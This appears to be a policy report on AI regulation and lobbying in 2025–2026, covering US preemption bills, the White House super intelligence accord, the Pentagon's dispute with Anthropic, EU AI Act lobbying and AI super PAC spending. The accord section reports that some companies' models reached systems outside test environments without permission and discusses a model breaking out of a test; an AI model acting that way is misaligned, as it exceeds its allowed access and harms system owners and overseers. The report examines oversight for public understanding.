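| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal duties for developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | None | Senate removed it |
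| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and threats to funding | None | State laws continue |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits twice a year | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Uniform national standards in their place | Risk plans, independent audits and incident reports | Not passed |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Override | Duty of care, with a federal power to block unsafe models | No agreed law |

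Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the 269-page Great American AI Act, which would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on the largest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Trahan among the bill's five original cosponsors.

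The Senate negotiators (Cruz, majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar) went further. Under terms Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks, developers would have to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises the Reuters report and says the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

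The choice of tester could matter more than the wording of the duty. If a company picks and pays its own tester, the government will depend on that company for the facts it needs to block a release. This dependence is a clear route to information capture. Government testers would reduce it, but only if they had enough staff, computing power and access to the models.

The Senate talks produced no law that autumn. Trump opposed regulation and members had not reached a consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Bills that have not passed will lapse in January, when a new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the election could also bring a federal standard. Democrats have less reason than Republicans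 to give up state laws for little in return, so the companies will probably have to concede at least as much for preemption as they did in the autumn talks.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Several had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments, in some cases without permission from those systems' owners.

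The text is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- a separate internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
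- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

Trump called the AI safety accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. If a model breaks out of a test and enters another company's network, the company's controls should detect it. If they don't, the internal team or the auditor should discover the weakness, and the board committee should make management repair it. The accord provides no next step if the committee does nothing.

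Critics see the accord as a substitute for law. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). A company could hire a friendly auditor, ask it narrow questions and keep the answers private. Wheeler had made a similar complaint about the administration's plan for national AI legislation, writing that "power does not regulate itself" (Wheeler, in *The empty national AI policy framework*). His employer, the Brookings Institution, discloses that its donors include Google, Amazon and Meta, so he was criticising a policy that favours some of its funders.

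The politics of the day support the critics. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, promised "steady hands" but no legislation. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Yet 73 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). With midterm elections five weeks away, both the president and the companies had something to gain from an agreement that looked like action.

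The accord's text supports the view that it prepares for law, since it says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Amodei also told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The view also has a precedent in July 2023, when seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. Three months later he ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which shows how easily a later president can undo such a step when no statute backs it.

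The accord goes further than California law on outside audits, because legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53. If the companies do hire auditors, it will be easier for Congress to require audits later and harder for companies to call them impractical. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and a later law might simply adopt whatever they choose, which would be an effective form of agenda-setting. For now, the accord serves as a substitute for a federal law that does not exist.

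### What the companies ask for in writing

Despite the six signatures, the companies had large disagreements. In March 2025 they commented to the White House on its planned AI strategy. OpenAI proposed relief from state laws for companies that shared their models with the federal government. Google also wanted Congress to override state laws. Anthropic concentrated on government testing of models for national security risks and on tighter controls on chip exports. It later opposed the ten-year ban, though Amodei wanted a federal transparency standard and was not defending state regulation for its own sake.

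Anthropic and Nvidia disagree most sharply about export controls. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy. In April 2025 Anthropic asked the government to keep and strengthen the rule, and described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales". The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

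Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia earns more if it can sell to more countries, while Anthropic gains if Chinese competitors can't get enough chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had pressed his case with Trump in person. But some officials believed that Chinese companies would be less dangerous rivals if they stayed dependent on American hardware, which was a reason for the policy change apart from Nvidia's profits.

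By September 2026, AI executives were publicly calling for regulation while Trump and Congress held back, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). This reverses the usual picture of capture, but a company risks little by calling for rules in general when it expects none to pass. Whether it supports a specific bill with penalties is a better guide to its position. Anthropic supported one such bill, SB 53, after helping to weaken SB 1047. Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks. A bill from those talks might have imposed a serious federal duty on OpenAI, but it would also have overridden state laws, as the company had wanted since 2025. Some critics suspect that large developers like safety rules because smaller competitors can't afford to comply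 with them.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic had more trouble with the government as a supplier than as a lobbyist. The US military was using its Claude models on classified networks, and the company wanted assurances that the models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restriction beyond the law. The National (2026) notes that the White House took a regulatory approach to Anthropic despite its general commitment to deregulation.

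In February 2026, the day after Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage or exploit. The label shuts a company out of defence work and pressures other contractors to stop using its products.

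Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Four days after that ruling, Amodei was at the White House to sign the accord. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

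The Pentagon had a serious argument. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that its maker won't change or withhold it during an operation, and elected governments, not suppliers, normally decide how to use weapons. But the government could have met that concern by buying from someone else. The California court concluded that the designation went further and punished a company for the terms it had proposed.

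Capture theory does little to explain this case. Anthropic was spending record sums on lobbying and had a product the military valued, but the government still overrode it. The dispute did not weaken the industry as a whole, because a competitor was ready to take the work. A supplier that wants limits on military use now risks losing far more than one contract, even though Congress has never voted on whether such limits should exist.

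## How have technology companies shaped the EU's AI Act?

Technology companies won large concessions while the European Union was writing its AI Act, but several of them failed to prevent the law from putting binding duties on developers of the most capable models. Companies have since had more chances to influence how strict the Act is in practice, because it leaves much of its detail to a code of practice and to technical standards. In 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's main requirements. Much of the evidence comes from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Its conclusions are partisan, but many rest on official meeting records and on lobbying papers that it or its partners obtained.

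The Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by how people use them. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Systems for high-risk uses, in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face few rules or none. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047.

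### Who answers for a general-purpose model?

The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, regulated uses of AI and contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. Suppose a software firm builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of an OpenAI model. The firm would clearly have duties because the use is high-risk, but legislators had to decide whether OpenAI should have some too. Model developers wanted the duties to fall on whoever used the model for a risky purpose.

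OpenAI made this argument in a seven-page paper to EU officials in September 2022. Time magazine obtained the paper through freedom of information requests (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for minor tasks in sensitive fields, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

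The European Parliament's version of June 2023 left out the amendment and gave "foundation models" lighter duties, an approach OpenAI supported. "They got what they asked for," a campaigner at European Digital Rights told Time. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Six months after OpenAI sent its paper, Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, so the paper cannot have settled the matter. Google and Microsoft were making the same case, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's lobbying affected the result.

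The negotiators' proposal came in March 2023, when members of the European Parliament (MEPs) reported 67 meetings on AI, more than in any other month that year. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 277 such meetings by October, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. At the Commission, senior officials held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The group later put the corporate share of the Commission's meetings in 2023 at 78 per cent. These counts show who had access, but usually not what they asked for.

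Papers that the Swedish government released are more useful, because they contain the wording that companies proposed during the final negotiations. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own suggestions beside the three institutions' drafts. The table below compares some of the companies' requests with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Request | Who asked | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
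| Don't class general-purpose models as high-risk by default | OpenAI | Granted: they have separate rules |
| Exempt minor tasks in high-risk fields | OpenAI | Largely granted: narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, and the provider makes the assessment |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Granted: developers of systemic-risk models must test them, but need not hire outsiders |
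| Report energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Microsoft | Largely granted: developers must document energy use |
| Reject a special tier for advanced models | Google | Refused: models with systemic risk have extra duties |
| Drop copyright disclosure | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused: developers must publish a summary of their training data |
| Limit transparency duties to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | Refused: the duties also cover chatbots and generated text |

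This mixed record does not support the Observatory's claim that companies "successfully captured the policy-making process". But the exemption for minor tasks was more valuable than other requests because it lets a company decide for itself whether the strictest rules apply to its product. Parliament's lawyers warned during the negotiations that the proposed version gave producers too much freedom to make that decision, and more than 100 civil society organisations called it a dangerous loophole.

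### The push by France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models in the Act, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Two European start-ups had lobbied for this position. One of them, the German developer Aleph Alpha, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), and its founder attended a retreat with the whole German cabinet. Its lobbying papers argued that the EU should regulate applications but not models, and the German government adopted this position.

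Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was an adviser to the French company Mistral and its main lobbyist. In 2022, while in office, he said that "we need more regulation", but a year later he argued that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. French senators criticised the apparent conflict of interest. After a dinner with President Macron, the founder of Dust, another French start-up, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next.

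Both governments also had their own interest in building a European AI industry that could compete with American companies, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha were their best hopes. The start-ups' lobbying may have given ministers arguments for a position they already favoured more than it changed their minds.

The negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. It included binding rules for models, which the three governments had opposed, but the heavier duties covered only models above the computing threshold. According to the Observatory, only GPT-4 met that threshold at the time, so the heavier duties applied to an American competitor but to neither start-up, much as Stigler would have predicted. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us". Aleph Alpha's founder credited "a lot of work" for late improvements.

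Two months later Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Insiders had noticed that the large American companies lobbied less as the talks neared their end. This is weak evidence of an arrangement, because those companies had good reason to stand back while European firms made a similar case to European governments.

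### The code of practice

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and, for the most capable models, manage systemic risks. The code of practice describes in detail how to do this (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*). Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can more easily show that they comply with the Act.

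Nearly 400 organisations took part in drafting the code between September 2024 and July 2025. Developers were heavily outnumbered, as Google complained in a private meeting with the Commission, but they had much better access to the experts who chaired the drafting. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, the chairs held separate workshops with developers, and nearly half of the invited companies were American. Other participants joined crowded online meetings where they could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions beforehand. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

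The drafters needed the developers' expertise, but excluding critics from the workshops increased the risk of information capture, because nobody there could challenge what the companies told the chairs.

Lobbying papers link Google and Microsoft to at least one change. Both companies asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the list of risks that developers must assess to a list of optional ones, and the third draft moved it. The same draft replaced a duty to run copyright checks on other people's datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". As with Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, a written request came before a matching change, but here no drafter has publicly credited the companies.

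The companies argued that the code went beyond the Act. They were partly right about discrimination, because the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to a model's most advanced capabilities, and an ordinary model can discriminate too. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights, so the drafters could have kept discrimination on the code's list.

The final code of July 2025 kept more of the rules on catastrophic risks. Signatories must assess whether a model could escape human control or help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate the public. They must normally bring in outside evaluators, which the Act does not require. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

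Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", refused to sign. The Act's duties still apply to Meta, and it must show in some other way that it meets them.

Every developer had some power over the drafters of the EU AI Code of Practice because it could refuse to sign. A civil society participant told the Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if companies did not sign, so officials wanted to give them just enough to get them to sign. The WHO has the same problem with drug companies, which can decline to sign its contracts. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government added pressure with a letter criticising the code. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the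 EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained that the Commission again gave a few American companies privileged access near the end of drafting.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, defended the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Her critics would accept that description but object that some stakeholders' needs were put ahead of others'.

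The Commission had also hired consultants to help organise the process, and the lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised comments, a more limited role than writing rules. A professor of public management told the Observatory that such ties were "not illegal" but could be a political problem. In June 2025, the two campaign groups took their complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions (Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025)).

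### Who writes the technical standards?

For high-risk systems, the Act sets goals and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. EU product law has worked this way since the 1980s. As *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains, legislation defines "essential requirements" and gives manufacturers some freedom in how to meet them. Once the Commission approves a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies.

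The wording of a standard can therefore decide what the law requires. Suppose a bank's AI model wrongly rejects 5 per cent of creditworthy men and 15 per cent of creditworthy women. The Act requires the model's supplier to look for bias and take appropriate steps against it. If the standard caps the gap between these rates at two percentage points, the supplier must fix the model. If the standard only lists steps for finding and reducing bias, the supplier can follow them all and be presumed to comply even if a large gap remains. The chair of the committee writing the AI standards acknowledges that standards bodies usually prefer to specify a process.

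That committee, JTC 21, belongs to two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which do not publish its members' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found 143 apparent members through LinkedIn and other public sources. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent, while only 13 came from civil society. The Commission told the group in January 2025 that industry was still in the majority.

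A year later, however, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members, citing a questionnaire the committee had begun in March 2025. Neither figure covers the whole committee. It has more than 200 experts, so the Observatory missed at least 57. The corporate share of a 200-member committee would be 39 per cent if none of those 57 worked for companies or consultancies, and 68 per cent if all of them did.

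Who has time to take part may matter more than the headcount. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a multinational can join the body of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled that people from seven countries who made the same point turned out to "all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. They must present their national body's agreed position, though they can help to shape it. Consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business groups get EU funding to attend but have no vote.

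The Commission replies that standards need industry's expertise and that companies are their main users. It adds that the small-business group leads the working group on risk management. The best evidence that companies do not control the outcome is their failure to get Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that a Microsoft employee had edited. According to one committee member, large technology companies pushed hard for it to be used for quality management. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because it deals with risk to the organisation, while the Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and rights.

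The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into the standards on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she found no maladministration and that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them. She also suggested how the Commission could push the standards bodies to be more open. The Commission had argued that releasing drafts and minutes would harm those bodies' commercial interests, since they sell the standards they write.

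### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The part that amends the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from August 2027 to August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

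Industry had openly and repeatedly asked for a delay. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, quotes the submissions. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, wanted at least 12 months between the publication of standards and the start of the high-risk duties. CCIA, another trade association, made a similar request, and Meta wanted a pause while the EU rewrote the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also found that Meta had met MEPs from parties the two organisations class as far right 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the whole previous term.

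The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) notes that seven of the eight changes the groups examined match industry positions closely. That count includes changes to privacy law. A match also does not show who persuaded whom. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited the companies and associations to answer the allegations, and DigitalEurope (2026) replied to clarify its positions.

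The companies did not get everything they wanted. CCIA welcomed the proposed delay but called for "bolder" action, including a higher computing threshold for systemic risk, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The proposal left the risk tiers and the main duties unchanged, as the law firm Kennedys points out in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The Commission did want to stop requiring companies to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules, a change DigitalEurope had sought. But apart from the delays, the final law gave companies less relief than expected (datenrecht.ch, *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*).

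The Commission blamed the delay on slow preparation by member states and on companies' need for time to adapt. Unfinished standards gave the Commission a strong practical reason for the delay. As of February 2026, it had not approved any for the Act. Without them, a small company would have had to work out alone what "appropriate" or "acceptable" meant. But industry's role in the standards complicates this explanation. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some participants suspected large companies of stalling, though they offered no proof.

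The Commission could also have written its own specifications, as the Act allows when standards are late or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to, though it might issue guidance. This choice fits its wider politics, as President Ursula von der Leyen had made competitiveness a priority and Virkkunen had promised to apply the Act in an "innovation-friendly" way. The Trump administration had threatened tariffs over European action against American technology companies, and its letter about the code had also urged the EU to pause the Act. Industry, Washington and the Commission's own leaders all favoured a delay, so the public record cannot show that lobbying was decisive.

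The Act's safeguards for listed uses such as credit scoring will now apply 16 months later than planned, which leaves the people they were meant to protect exposed for longer. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. Companies may ask for more time, because the new dates are fixed and any standard published after December 2026 will give them less than the 12 months' preparation that DigitalEurope wanted.

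## What did the AI industry's election money buy in 2026?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 US congressional elections and lost most of the close general election races they entered. The industry's two largest networks also spent against each other in the most expensive AI contest of the year. The money may still influence legislation, but the new Congress has not yet voted on AI because it does not meet until January 2027.

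### Who paid

Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). By November 2026, the two founders, their firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had given the network $125 million, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the journalism group Bellingcat. OpenAI itself is not among these donors, though news reports often describe the network as its side of the fight.

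Public First began a few months later as a counterweight. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes freezing state laws unless adequate federal rules replace them. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Each network has one super PAC for Democratic candidates and one for Republicans.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be spent on elections. This condition is weaker than it seems, because a nonprofit that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Public First Action has passed about $24 million to its super PACs, and the public cannot see where most of that money came from. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First.

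Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker, attributes $1.9 million of spending to Meta up to 22 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Innovation Council Action, another group in favour of light regulation, pledged around $100 million.

### Why the totals differ

The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants tighter campaign finance rules, says AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the midterms (*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation*, 2026). Molly White, a writer critical of the cryptocurrency industry, counted only $79 million in spending by AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats (*A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, 2026).

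Both totals can be right because the first counts gifts, including gifts to nonprofits, while the second counts what super PACs spent for or against federal candidates. If Andreessen gives a dollar to Leading the Future, and it passes the dollar to its Democratic arm, Think Big, which spends it on an advertisement, the same dollar appears in the records three times. The $79 million also leaves out state elections, staff costs and unspent money. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

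By White's count, $50.2 million of the spending helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Around half of the Democratic sum went to a single primary in Manhattan, where both networks were fighting over the same candidate, so the difference is not evidence that the industry prefers Democrats.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million in support by including other groups that favour AI safety rules. On either count, roughly twice as much AI money was spent for Bores as against him.

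Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator who won 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and he then pledged to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

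Leading the Future's money may therefore have kept a prominent opponent out of Congress, but the seat went to someone with similar policies. The network did not celebrate publicly, which a critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took as a sign that it knew it had not caused the result. Public First spent more, but the candidate it wanted in Congress lost.

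### Advertisements that leave out AI

Leading the Future's early advertisements against Bores attacked his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for the US immigration enforcement agency. One of the network's backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

This was typical. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican counterpart, American Mission, called the Texas candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both advertisements. The Gober advertisement came closest to mentioning AI when it referred to technology investment to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Public First's super PACs also varied what they said about Trump to suit the audience.

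Two surveys may explain this. In a March survey that Rogelberg cites, 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so a candidate who praised AI could lose votes. But AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues by importance in another survey, so criticising it might not win many. Voters therefore learn little about the policy at stake, though the candidate knows who paid for the help.

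### The general election

Both networks spent most of their money in the primaries, $50.7 million by Sledge's count. Only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The AI industry spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other close race, backing the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The table shows the larger sums of AI money in close races, as reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

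| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Stan puts it at $4.8 million) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, from the same group | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary, from Public First | Lost in November |
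| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from a group that wants stronger AI rules | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary, from Public First | Won |

Almost every loser in the table was a Republican in a year when Democrats took both chambers, so the AI money may have made no difference. Anger at the industry could have contributed to the losses, since voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same night. But it is impossible to tell from the results how much was due to that anger and how much to a national swing.

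### Payments through Delaware

Super PACs must report whom they pay. American Mission and Think Big have each sent more than 90 per cent of their spending to two Delaware corporations, which were registered on the same day and list mail centres as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). In May the Campaign Legal Center alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that these were shell companies that hid the real recipients (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). By October payments to the two corporations had passed $30 million, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

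The arrangement hides the consultants and advertising firms, though the donors and candidates appear elsewhere in the filings. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether a super PAC shares contractors with a campaign, which is one way to spot illegal coordination. The complaint is an allegation, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### What a win rate hides

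A super PAC can back the winner in nearly every race it enters without affecting any of the results. The clearest figures are for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, whose spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. If they had lost all 18, Fairshake's win rate would still have been 80 per cent. About half of its spending backed losing candidates.

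AI super PACs choose their races in a similar way. Across the crypto and AI networks combined, safe bets made up 61 per cent of the contests but only 18 per cent of the money. White thinks the small sums reward loyal politicians as well as raising the win rate.

Primaries complicate this, because a seat that is safe in November may have been competitive in the spring. Fox News reported that Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to three candidates in Republican districts where the primary was expected to decide the winner. But Trump had already endorsed two of the three. One of the districts, in Montana, was still too close to call the morning after the general election.

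### Does the money frighten other legislators?

One new member of the House has little power over AI law. White told NPR that the super PACs were mainly "sending a message to other candidates" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, gave Rogelberg a similar account. Leading the Future warns politicians that it will target them if they push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First promises to support them if they do.

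Scaring members of Congress would cost Leading the Future much less than campaigning against them all. Campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores would cost more than $4 billion if it ran them against all 535 members, but it only needs members to think they could be next. Suppose sponsoring an AI bill gives a member a 1 in 20 chance of facing such a campaign, and the campaign would cut the member's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill would then lower that chance by half a percentage point on average. A member who cares about AI would probably accept that, but one who sees it as the 29th most important issue might sponsor something else.

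In the examples on record, politicians showed more defiance than fear. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state senate and won. Bores said after his defeat that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Members of Congress from both parties also proposed federal safety duties in 2026, when the super PACs were already active.

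This is only weak evidence against deterrence. Politicians who quietly drop a bill are harder to find than those who speak out, because they leave no record and have good reason to give another explanation. The federal proposals also included preemption, Leading the Future's top priority. A better test would compare how many AI bills members sponsored before and after August 2025, and check whether the change was larger among those facing a difficult primary.

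### The cryptocurrency precedent

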